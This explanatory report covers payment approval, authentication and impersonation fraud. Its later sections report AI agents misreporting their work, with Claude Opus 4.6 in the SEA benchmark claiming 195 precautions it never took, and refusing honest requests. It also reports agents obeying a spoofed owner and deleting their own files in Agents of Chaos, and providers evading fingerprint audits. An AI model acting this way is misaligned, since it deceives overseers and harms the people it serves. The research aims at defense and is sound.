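An audit cost less than $0.16 in requests and used a few minutes of graphics processor time. The test cannot check models such as Claude Opus, because Anthropic does not release their weights.

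### Imitated and inherited fingerprints

A provider can train one model to copy another's fingerprint. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026), a cheaply adapted weaker model consistently passed as a stronger one in representative fingerprint tests and remained useful for ordinary requests. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret as a defense but does not test this.

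Fingerprints can also change without deliberate imitation. Tian found that a model taking over a conversation picks up the style of the model that wrote the earlier turns. A text classifier's detection rate for DeepSeek fell from 97% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation to 72% when it took over from Claude Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

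Random-number questions still exposed every substitute after such a handover. But long conversations also changed the genuine models' answers, so comparing them with answers from fresh conversations wrongly flagged Sonnet as a substitute in 28% of cases and Google's Gemma 3 in 100%.

Tian got better results by sending the same conversation to the official model and comparing its replies with the service's. After four turns, the comparison caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. It requires access to the official model at the time of the audit, because references collected a few days later gave more false alarms.

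Providers may also recognize fingerprint tests. A simple classifier that Tian trained on several kinds of test question identified 98% of them and misclassified 1% of ordinary requests. A dishonest provider could relay the test questions to the genuine model and answer everything else with the cheap one. Hardware attestation, where a provider offers it, avoids this weakness because it does not depend on how the model answers.

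### Personhood credentials

A website could admit people by asking for a credential instead of testing their abilities. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. The credentials depend on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. A government or other organization would check each applicant offline before issuing one, for example by meeting them or examining a physical document.

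The proposal requires an issuer to give each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder to use a different pseudonym on every service. The holder's device gives the site a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. A person who returns to a site has the same pseudonym there, so the site can enforce a limit of one account or keep out someone it has banned. Even if sites and issuers share their records, they cannot connect the person's activity across services.

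Like a passkey, the credential does not become easier to forge as AI improves. But it is only as reliable as the offline check, and one person could hold several credentials if there are several issuers.

As with any key, the proof does not show who is using the credential now. A holder could lend it to an agent to open accounts or pass a check for humans. Because of the privacy rules, nobody can see that one credential is in use on hundreds of sites at once.

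The device could require a fingerprint scan for every proof so that the agent could not use the credential alone, but the holder could still scan a finger each time the agent asked. Lending the credential to an agent may sometimes be desirable, since a site might accept an agent that acts for a real person. Adler and colleagues want the credentials to help against agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve, but proof of personhood alone does not show what the holder allowed the agent to do.

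Limiting each person to one credential makes large-scale abuse harder. If there is one issuer and each credential allows one account, someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts has to obtain credentials from 10,000 people. But a thief who wants to steal $250,000 needs only one credential, which can belong to someone other than the finance director because it doesn't reveal its owner.

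## Experiments with people who check and approve

A message on a second channel can show the finance director what she is approving, but she still has to notice if something is wrong. In the gateway simulations, software took her place, and the researchers chose its error rates. Experiments with people suggest that approvers often miss changes, sometimes even when told to look for them.

### Text-message codes at a simulated bank

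Many banks have confirmed transfers by text message. The message repeats the amount and the payee's account number and contains a code, which the customer copies into the bank's website. If malicious software on the computer changes the account number, the message shows the changed number, and an attentive customer will not enter the code.

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008), 92 participants at Queensland University of Technology made transfers at a simulated bank, and the researchers altered some of the account numbers. According to the summary in *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), 21% of attacks succeeded when half the digits changed, and 61% succeeded when only one digit in eight changed.

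In *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), a news item from the university, AlZomai described the obvious attacks slightly differently, as changing five or more digits. He also said that one in five online transactions was vulnerable, but the 21% covers only transfers that the researchers attacked.

The 61% is close to a worst case. Only 72 of the 100 million possible eight-digit numbers differ from a given number in exactly one digit, so a thief would struggle to obtain a suitable account. The international account numbers used in Europe also contain check digits that expose any single changed digit. But these numbers are much longer, so Alzomai and colleagues expect people to find them harder to compare.

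The director would have more to notice in a $250,000 request for a new payee than in a few wrong digits. But an attacker could keep the regular supplier's name and the $2,500 amount and change only the account number, which is close to what the participants faced.

### A device that reads the payment aloud

In *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (2016), Alhanahnah and Chadwick of the University of Kent tested whether people notice more when they hear payment details as well as see them. They designed a small device that plugs into a computer and both shows and speaks the account number and amount of each payment. The user presses a button to accept or decline. The trials used a software version of the device in a pop-up window.

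Ten students entered five payments with a silent version, then five with the speaking version. In each set, the bank changed one digit of one account number. Seven students missed the change with the silent version and four with the speaking one. If speech made no difference, a gap this large would still appear at least a quarter of the time. Practice may also have helped, since the speaking version always came second.

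For a second trial, the researchers recruited paid workers online and gave each worker one version. The bank again altered one payment in five, changing anything from a single digit to the whole account number. Only 12% of workers using the silent version and 33% of those using the speaking version noticed.

These rates probably understate what a careful person would notice. The researchers kept only 413 of 2,249 submissions and could not tell workers who overlooked the change from those who accepted everything without checking. Still, two-thirds of the workers who heard the payment read aloud accepted the altered version.

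### Vigilance after a first attack

Kiljan (2017), in *Exploring, Expanding and Evaluating Usable Security in Online Banking*, repeated the one-digit attack with ten students, who made payments over six days. Emails stood in for the secure second channel. The students had instructions to compare the details carefully. They confirmed 10 of the 33 payments that the software altered (30%) and refused none of the 35 genuine ones.

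Six of the ten students missed at least one attack, and five of those six had started with a genuine payment. Three of the four who caught every attack had faced one on their first attempt. Kiljan suggests that people become more careful once they have noticed an attack, though ten students are too few to establish this.

Haste explains only some of the mistakes. Of the ten altered payments the students confirmed, two took them 14 and 22 seconds, and the other eight took at least 46 seconds each. The fastest correct refusal took 51 seconds. The students worked unsupervised and may have spent part of that time on other things. Even so, a forced 30-second wait before approving would probably not have prevented most of these errors.

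### False screens

Malicious software on a phone can cover the real payment details with false ones, so that even a careful reader approves the wrong payment. *Usable Confirmation Method in Online Banking Transactions*, a Berlin thesis (Rajabi Pour Kiakolaie, 2024), tested a defense against these overlay attacks. The bank's app draws a new background of colored shapes behind each payment, and false details pasted over it should disturb the pattern.

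After a training video, 19 people judged 16 screens, half of which had been attacked. They recognized 87% of the attacked screens and 92% of the genuine ones, taking about seven seconds per screen. Ten people made no mistakes. One misunderstood the procedure and approved every screen after the first. Two others spotted an attack but ticked the boxes and confirmed the payment out of habit, then did so again.

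The participants knew they were looking for attacks, and they had to judge a pattern instead of comparing account numbers. The pattern also gives no warning if the screen is genuine but the payment is not the one the person wanted.

Sixteen of the participants used online banking, and only eight of them said they checked the account number in the confirmation app. Eleven believed, wrongly at the time, that a transfer goes through only if the payee's name is also correct. Someone who believes this may check the name and skip the number.

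### Comparing codes and copying them

People make a similar comparison when they pair two devices or verify a contact in a messaging app. Each screen shows a short code or a key fingerprint (a digest of a public key), and the user checks that the two match. If an attacker is intercepting the connection, the two normally differ.

This check depends on the user's attention. Two unrelated six-digit codes match by chance one time in a million. But if users overlooked mismatched codes as often as AlZomai's participants overlooked obvious changes, the attacker would succeed about 21% of the time, and a longer code would not help. The true rate may be lower, because two unrelated six-digit codes differ in more than five places on average.

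With a long fingerprint, the attacker can generate keys until one has a similar-looking fingerprint. Matching eight chosen characters, each with 16 possible values, takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which is feasible for a computer. A user who compared only the first four and last four characters would then see no difference.

If the user copies the code from one device to the other, software can compare the codes, so a careless user causes a failed connection instead of a successful attack. *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen) cites an experiment by Wiseman and colleagues on which codes are easiest to copy. It compared three short words from a list of 800, five alphanumeric characters, and nine digits. Each format had at least 500 million possible values. People found the words easiest.

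### Repeated prompts and number matching

Number matching is meant to stop users from approving prompts out of fatigue or reflex, the problem that led NIST to reject compare-and-approve prompts. The login screen shows a number that the user has to enter on the phone, so someone who did not start the login has no number to enter.

The protection depends on how the user enters the number. If the phone shows three choices and the user taps one at random, an attacker who sends ten prompts gets in about 98% of the time. If the user has to type two digits, ten random guesses succeed only about 10% of the time. An attacker on a call with the user can also read the number out. And if a hijacked agent is working inside a session that the director started, she will have the right number, but it doesn't show the payee or amount.

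People heed some warnings more than others. Alhanahnah and Chadwick cite Akhawe and Felt's large field study of web browsers. In that study, a tenth of users clicked through Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter clicked through Chrome's, and a third clicked through Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, so most users stopped at each kind of warning. But browsers rarely interrupt people like this, while an AI agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day.

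Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt.

The testers refused only 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with habituation, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful than a director with $250,000 at stake, because their own files were never at risk.

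Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, which is easier if they have not already approved many routine commands that day.

### How often users let agents proceed

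In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate does not by itself show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to object to some requests, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

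Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison was not controlled, so differences between users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

Experience seems to make people more willing to let an agent work alone. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

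Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and intervening. The second approach can work well for code, which a programmer can often restore, but it works poorly for a bank transfer if the money is gone before anyone can interrupt.

### When attacks are rare

A payments team might see one fraudulent request in thousands. The experiments used far more attacks:

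| Experiment | How often attacks occurred | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, false screens | Half of screens | 13% |
| Kiljan, one changed digit | About half of attempts | 30% |
| Kent, ten students | One payment in five | 70% silent, 40% with speech |
| Kent, online workers | One payment in five | 88% silent, 67% with speech |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | One prompt per session | 86% |

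People missed the fewest attacks where attacks were most common. Frequency may not be the reason, because the tasks differed and people in the first two experiments were told to look for discrepancies, while the Kent students thought they were testing how easy the devices were to use. But if noticing one attack makes people more alert, experiments with many attacks will make approvers seem better at catching attacks than they are at work.

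Higher stakes may instead make people more careful. Nobody in these experiments could lose real money to the attack, and the director may read a $250,000 request more closely than a student reads an invented one.

At a realistic attack rate, such as one fraudulent payment in 10,000, researchers would need about a million approvals to observe 100 attacks. Anthropic's design is a practical substitute because each tester met only one planted attack, so no earlier attack had put them on guard.

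A company could adapt this design by occasionally sending staff a harmless test payment with a wrong account number and recording whether they stop it. Kiljan proposes showing customers examples of attacks as a reminder, but has not measured how long the extra vigilance lasts.

When attacks are rare, mistaken refusals can far outnumber the attacks caught, as with liveness checks. The Berlin participants rejected 8% of genuine screens. Kiljan's students refused none of 35 genuine payments, but with so few attempts the true refusal rate could be as high as 10%.

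### Making approvals easier to get right

Companies can reduce the number of prompts by asking only about actions that are hard to undo. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions taken through its public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An approver who now sees 125 prompts would see about one under this rule, though the share of irreversible actions would be higher for a payments agent. The company would still need other limits on the remaining actions, since attackers in the gateway simulations often succeeded through actions that required no approval.

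For the few payments that do need approval, typing the payee's details is safer than reading them. Many German banks have used Sm@rt TAN-plus, a handheld device on which customers re-enter some of the payment details. The customer's bank card calculates a code from what they typed, and the bank rejects the payment if the code does not match the details it received, so a typing mistake blocks the customer's own payment. When a device only displays the details, a customer who just glances at them may approve a thief's payment. Alhanahnah and Chadwick concluded that Sm@rt TAN-plus might be preferable to their own device for that reason, although it takes more effort to use.

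Kiljan and colleagues propose having the customer enter the payment details only once, on a trusted device. The device produces a code containing the details and proof that nobody has changed them, and the customer copies the code into the computer. In a timing test in Kiljan's thesis, people who did not have to compare details confirmed payments faster. But they used an ordinary web page instead of the trusted device, and Kiljan did not attack their payments.

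Typing helps only if the details come from a source the attacker doesn't control. If the director copies the account number from an invoice the agent forwarded, she may type in the thief's account number. She should take the number from an earlier record or confirm it by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file.

Software can also compare the digits for the customer. Alzomai and colleagues proposed having the customer photograph the computer screen with a phone, which would read the details and check them against the bank's text message. In their 2010 test, the phone read 49 of 60 photographs correctly.

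For an agent's request, the payment system could instead compare the payee and amount with its own records and show any differences first. The director's phone might show "New account, never paid before" and "100 times the usual amount" above the full details. These experiments did not test that layout. If most new accounts are genuine, the director may learn to ignore the new-account warning too.

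## Records from real use: payment fraud and impersonation cases

Banks' fraud records cover people who lost their own money, whereas most volunteers in experiments risk none of theirs. In Europe, the records also show which payments went through strong customer authentication, which requires two independent factors.

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect payment fraud data across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before. That was about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or €1 in every €50,000.

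| 2024 | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €1.3 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Fraud as a share of payment value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
| Share of payment value with strong authentication | 64% | 77% |
| Fraud rate without strong authentication, compared with the rate with it | Twice as high within the EEA, three times as high outside it | Lower |
| Share of fraud in which someone manipulated the payer | Less than 10% | 74% |

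### Why authenticated transfers show more fraud

The card figures suggest that strong authentication works, but they don't come from a controlled comparison. Most in-person card payments without strong authentication are contactless purchases in shops, and in-person payments have a much lower fraud rate than remote ones. Including these low-risk purchases makes the benefit of authentication look smaller than it is. However, thieves with stolen card details can also look for sellers that don't require authentication, which exaggerates the benefit.

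Some thieves probably avoid authentication by moving their fraud across borders. The card fraud rate was about 17 times higher when the seller's payment company was outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication, than for domestic payments. If part of that fraud moved there from Europe, authentication protects the payments it covers but prevents less fraud overall than the comparison implies.

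Credit transfers had a higher fraud rate with authentication than without it. The EBA and ECB explain that banks usually authenticate the larger or riskier transfers. The exemptions cover payments that thieves have little reason or opportunity to attack, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank. Payments that companies send through secure corporate systems are also exempt, and their fraud rate was around 0.0001%, a tenth of the rate for all credit transfers.

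A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose thieves target 40 of every million transfers to outside payees, but only one of every million transfers between a customer's own accounts. The bank authenticates only the transfers to outside payees, which stops three-quarters of the attacks on them. Ten frauds then succeed per million authenticated transfers, compared with one per million unauthenticated transfers. Authenticated transfers look ten times as risky, even though authentication prevented 30 frauds per million.

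The European figures therefore cannot show how much authentication reduced fraud. That would require comparing similar payments with and without authentication, preferably chosen at random. The report's figures also can't be used to compare fraud before and after the requirement, because they start in 2022 and the requirement took effect in 2020.

One exemption, for trusted payees, did have a higher fraud rate than credit transfers as a whole. Customers use strong authentication once to add a payee to a trusted list, and can then pay that payee without it. A thief who gets an account onto the list can use it repeatedly. A company that lets an agent pay approved suppliers without asking for confirmation takes a similar risk, so adding a supplier should require at least as careful a check as making a large payment.

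### Payers who approve the fraud themselves

Thieves who persuaded customers to send them money accounted for 65% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The value of this fraud grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while all other credit transfer fraud stayed at roughly €0.7 billion.

Authentication can work perfectly in these cases. The real customer approves the correct amount on their own phone, but has been deceived about who will receive the money or why. If someone convinces a finance director that a supplier has changed banks, she will approve the new account number on a trusted display because it is the number she expects.

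Thieves who altered an existing payment order accounted for only about 1% of credit transfer fraud by value in late 2024. Dynamic linking is meant to stop this attack, so the low figure may mean the rule works, but it could also mean that thieves find it easier to deceive the customer.

Banks themselves classify each fraud, and the classification affects who pays. They generally have to refund payments the customer did not authorize, which gives them a reason to record a doubtful case as one in which the customer was deceived into authorizing the payment. According to the EBA (2025), customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion in losses from credit transfer fraud.

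Instant transfers leave less time to discover a deception. In the countries with complete data, the number of fraudulent instant transfers rose by 175% between early 2022 and late 2024, while the number of all instant transfers rose by 98%. The amount stolen per transfer fell, so the fraud rate by value also fell.

Since October 2025, most payment companies in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before they send a transfer. The 2024 figures predate this rule, so they can't show its effect. The check should help when a thief keeps the supplier's name and swaps the account number, but it won't help when a director has agreed to pay a new company that the thief controls.

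### Account takeovers: codes, prompts and keys

A thief who gets into the director's account may not have to deceive her. The best-known figures on how well different checks protect accounts are now seven years old and come from a year-long study of account takeover attempts by Google and two American universities. The table, from Google's *New research* (2019), shows the share of attacks that each check stopped.

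| Check | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. A security key is a small device that signs a website's challenge, as a passkey does. Google did not say how many such users there were, and people who buy security keys are probably more careful than average. But the result fits the design, since the key does not work on a copied site.

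Some of the targeted attacks came from groups that charged about $750 to break into one account. They sent emails posing as relatives, colleagues or officials and kept trying for a month or more. At these success rates, three independent attempts would defeat text codes 56% of the time and phone prompts 27% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some people learn from the first one and others fall for the same trick repeatedly.

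More recent figures look far better. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity. They estimated that multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password, reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Dedicated phone apps worked better than text codes. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) repeats the claim that multifactor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks.

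These percentages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* reports that more than 97% of identity-based attacks just guess passwords. Almost any second factor stops those. If 97 of 100 attacks are guesses, a check that stops every guess can miss one of the other three attacks and still block 99%. Those three matter most to the payments team, because a thief who wants $250,000 has good reason to do more than guess.

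### Relayed codes

Criminals no longer need technical skill to relay a login, because they can rent phishing kits. Microsoft describes Tycoon2FA, which appeared in August 2023, as one of the most widespread services renting them out. Its copies of company login pages relay the victim's password and code to the real site. When the real site accepts the login, it issues a session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in, and the kit captures the cookie.

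The thief can then use the account until the session ends or the site issues another challenge, so the $250,000 payment still needs its own check.

Tycoon2FA's pages sometimes include fake CAPTCHAs to avoid detection. The CAPTCHAs may also make the pages more convincing, because visitors have learned to associate them with security.

Tycoon2FA's activity was 54% lower in January 2026 than in December 2025. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) also discusses an operation by the company's Digital Crimes Unit against the service's infrastructure. A fall in attacks after such an operation would not show that codes had become harder to relay, and another supplier could offer the same method.

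In its latest annual security report, Microsoft (2026) still lists passkeys and other phishing-resistant login methods among the best safeguards. Microsoft sells login software, but its advice is consistent with the older Google data and with how passkeys work.

### Hijacked phone numbers

A thief can also take over the number that receives the codes. In a SIM swap, the thief persuades or bribes someone at the phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card the thief controls. Calls and texts to that number then go to the thief's phone.

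Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University reported in 2020 that they had tried to move ten of their own prepaid numbers to new SIM cards at each of five American carriers. They succeeded in all 30 attempts at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, and in nine of 20 at two smaller companies. Carriers have changed their procedures since, so these are not current success rates.

An attacker who controls a victim's phone number can get into many of their accounts. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) found that over 80% of the authentication it examined used text codes alone. Some accounts asked for more information, but an attacker could find it in another account that needed only a text code. A service that asks for a text code and a home address is therefore less safe than it looks if the victim's shopping account needs only the code and displays the address.

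In January 2024, someone took over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account on X and falsely announced that the agency had approved bitcoin funds. The agency later said the attacker had moved the phone number linked to the account to another device and then reset the password. Six months earlier, staff had asked X to turn off multifactor authentication because they were having trouble logging in.

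A callback also fails if the phone number has been hijacked, so the payments team should first check for a recent SIM change, as NIST advises, or use a second contact such as the director's assistant.

### Arup, Ferrari and the job interviews

The most famous impersonation cases help explain how a check fails or succeeds, but they are not useful for estimating how often, because companies and newspapers mostly report very large losses and lucky escapes. They rarely report frauds of ordinary size or frauds stopped by a routine callback. The engineering company Arup, for example, lost more than 10,000 times the average fraudulent credit transfer in the EEA, which was €2,155 in 2024.

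In early 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. The employee stopped suspecting one after a video call with people who appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

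Hong Kong police said the thieves had prepared the video in advance from public recordings and that the people on screen did not really interact with the employee. The attack was therefore closer to a replay than to a live face swap, and a single unexpected question would probably have exposed it. Such a question is weaker protection now because current tools can produce a live impostor who answers.

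The video call seemed to confirm the message, but the thieves controlled both. Contacting head office was the first independent check, and it exposed the fraud, but only after the transfers. If Arup's procedures had required that contact before the first payment, the quality of the video would have mattered very little.

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages, and then a call, from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller discussed a confidential deal and imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

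The question worked because it was unpredictable and the thief could not find the answer in time. Even a perfect voice clone would have failed, because the answer did not depend on how the caller sounded. But the executive was already suspicious of the voice and of the unfamiliar number the messages came from, and a less suspicious person might never have asked.

Dawid Moczadło, a co-founder of the security company Vidoc, described interviewing a job applicant in early 2025 whose face looked artificial. He challenged the applicant to put a hand in front of it. The applicant did not, and Moczadło ended the call.

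The applicant was caught because they refused the challenge, not because the picture had a visible flaw. Even when software can draw hands correctly, a person using it may still refuse if they are unsure it will work. But criminals now have tools that sometimes pass this challenge, and one who has practiced with them would have no reason to refuse. Honest applicants may also refuse a strange request, and nobody recorded how many do.

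The security training company KnowBe4 reported in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer after four video interviews. The worker was a real person who used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. KnowBe4's security software detected malicious programs on the new employee's laptop soon after it arrived. A liveness check such as the hand test would have correctly accepted the worker, because the interviewers were seeing a live person who was lying about their name.

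### When agents check their owner's identity

AI agents also have to decide whether the person giving them instructions is their owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. This was a laboratory study, but the agents used ordinary services and faced people who improvised, so it is closer to real use than most tests.

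In one attack, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the shared channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID number had not changed and refused to cooperate.

The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier attempt and accepted the name without checking the number. It deleted its memory and settings files and reassigned administrative access.

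Switching channels helped the attacker here because the attacker, not the verifier, chose the new channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent number in the agent's instructions so it is available in every conversation. This would have stopped an attacker using a false display name, but not one who had taken over the owner's real account.

Another researcher tested that situation by emailing two agents. The email claimed to come from their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had stolen his Discord and email accounts. Both agents rejected the story. They then asked for confirmation on Discord, and both accepted the reply from Andy's account, "I am still me, your creator," as proof.

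The agents were right, since nobody had stolen the account. But an impostor who controlled it would have sent the same reply, so the reply could not show whether it came from the owner or an impostor. The agents also compared their conclusions and treated their agreement as further evidence, but it added none because both had relied on the same account.

The sender offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as alternatives. One agent objected that accepting them would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". The objection was sound, but refusing the alternatives would have left a real owner who had lost those accounts with no way to regain access. The agents needed a contact outside Discord and email, chosen before the dispute began.

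These examples show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. The two agents that received the email ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may handle the situation differently.

### Evidence on callbacks

Companies seldom publish how many callbacks they make or how many frauds these expose. The closest thing to a controlled test involves AI agents instead of payments staff. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 320 scenarios, half in Chinese and half in English. In each, an attacker played by GPT-5.4 pretends to be a relative, colleague or official and tries to talk an agent into sending money or revealing a password. The agent has simulated banking, messaging and contacts apps, and it can try to check the story with someone else.

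The scenarios have four levels of difficulty. At the first two levels, the attacker knows little about the user, and any relatives the agent calls truthfully deny the story. At the third, the attacker knows much more and the agent cannot reach anyone. At the fourth, the attacker's accomplices answer the agent's calls and confirm the lie.

Across the 11 models in the Chinese scenarios, agents checked an average of 14.5% of suspicious claims, and 54% of attacks succeeded. GPT-6 did best, with 17% of attacks succeeding.

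Attacks succeeded much more often from the third level on. He et al. conclude that having a way to check is the main defense. The design doesn't support such a firm conclusion, because the attacker also knew more at that level. Closing the channels also probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since agents seldom used them when they were open.

A callback can backfire. At the fourth level, some agents called a family member, heard an accomplice confirm the story and then complied more readily.

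Checking more often did not by itself make a model safer. DeepSeek-v4 checked 32% of suspicious claims, the highest share, but 75% of attacks on it succeeded. GPT-6 checked only 14% and mostly resisted attacks by being cautious. Caution can also block legitimate requests. GPT-5.4 was nearly as hard to deceive as GPT-6 in the standard Chinese scenarios, but it refused 45% of requests in a separate set where real contacts had honest reasons to ask.

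Training can produce a better balance between resisting attacks and completing honest requests. He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for checking claims and penalizing it for dangerous actions. The share of successful attacks fell from 84% to 39%, which is still far too high for an agent that controls a company's bank account. On honest requests, the trained model checked first and then completed the task 77.5% of the time, and it refused only 5% of the time.

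Agents also falsely claimed to have taken precautions. In the 160 Chinese scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 claims about actions it never performed. In one kind of false claim, an agent said it had already called the police when it had not used any tool to do so. If the company lets an agent arrange callbacks, the payment system should therefore require a record from the phone system and ignore the agent's statement that it called.

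These are simulations, and payments staff may be more or less diligent than the agents, but the results suggest that making a callback possible is not enough. The payment system could hold the $250,000 until an employee enters the number they called, the time of the call and the payee the director named. A chat message is a poor substitute for the call, since Microsoft reports that attacks through Teams, its workplace chat and meeting service, are increasing.

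### Safe words and help-desk resets

In December 2024, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to confirm each other's identity. The idea is sound, because cloning a person's voice does not reveal the word. But the FBI provided no data with this advice on how often people remember the word, ask for it or give it away.

In Google's older study, knowledge-based questions, such as where the user last signed in, stopped as little as 10% of phishing attacks because victims told the attackers the answers. In a separate experiment, 34% of users could not recall their secondary email address. A safe word is a secret rather than a fact about its owner, but people can still forget it or tell it to a convincing caller.

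The payments team can reduce the second risk by asking for the word only on calls it places. The director should never give the word to someone who calls her. She and the team should also replace it after any call that someone else could have overheard.

People who lose their phones or forget their secrets call the help desk, and this happens too often for companies to treat it as an exception. In Google's experiment, 38% of users did not have access to their phone when a login challenge required it. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.2 million genuine users and found that 52% failed to sign in when challenged, though 97% got into their accounts within a short time. The other 3% would be about 36,000 people, some of whom would need help from a person.

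An attacker can make the same call. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, the cleaning products company Clorox accused its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, of giving a caller an employee's password and resetting the employee's multifactor authentication without checking who was calling. Clorox blames these resets for a cyberattack in August 2023 and claims $380 million in damages. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk tasks.

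If Clorox's account is right, the help desk removed the strong check on request, so the attacker did not need a cloned voice, a relay or a stolen phone. The director's passkey is no safer than the procedure for replacing it. A company could require her manager to confirm a reset in person or on a number already on file, and could notify all her existing devices. It could also accept the new passkey for logins immediately but not for payment approvals during the first day. The real director would then have time to object to a thief's reset before the $250,000 left the account.
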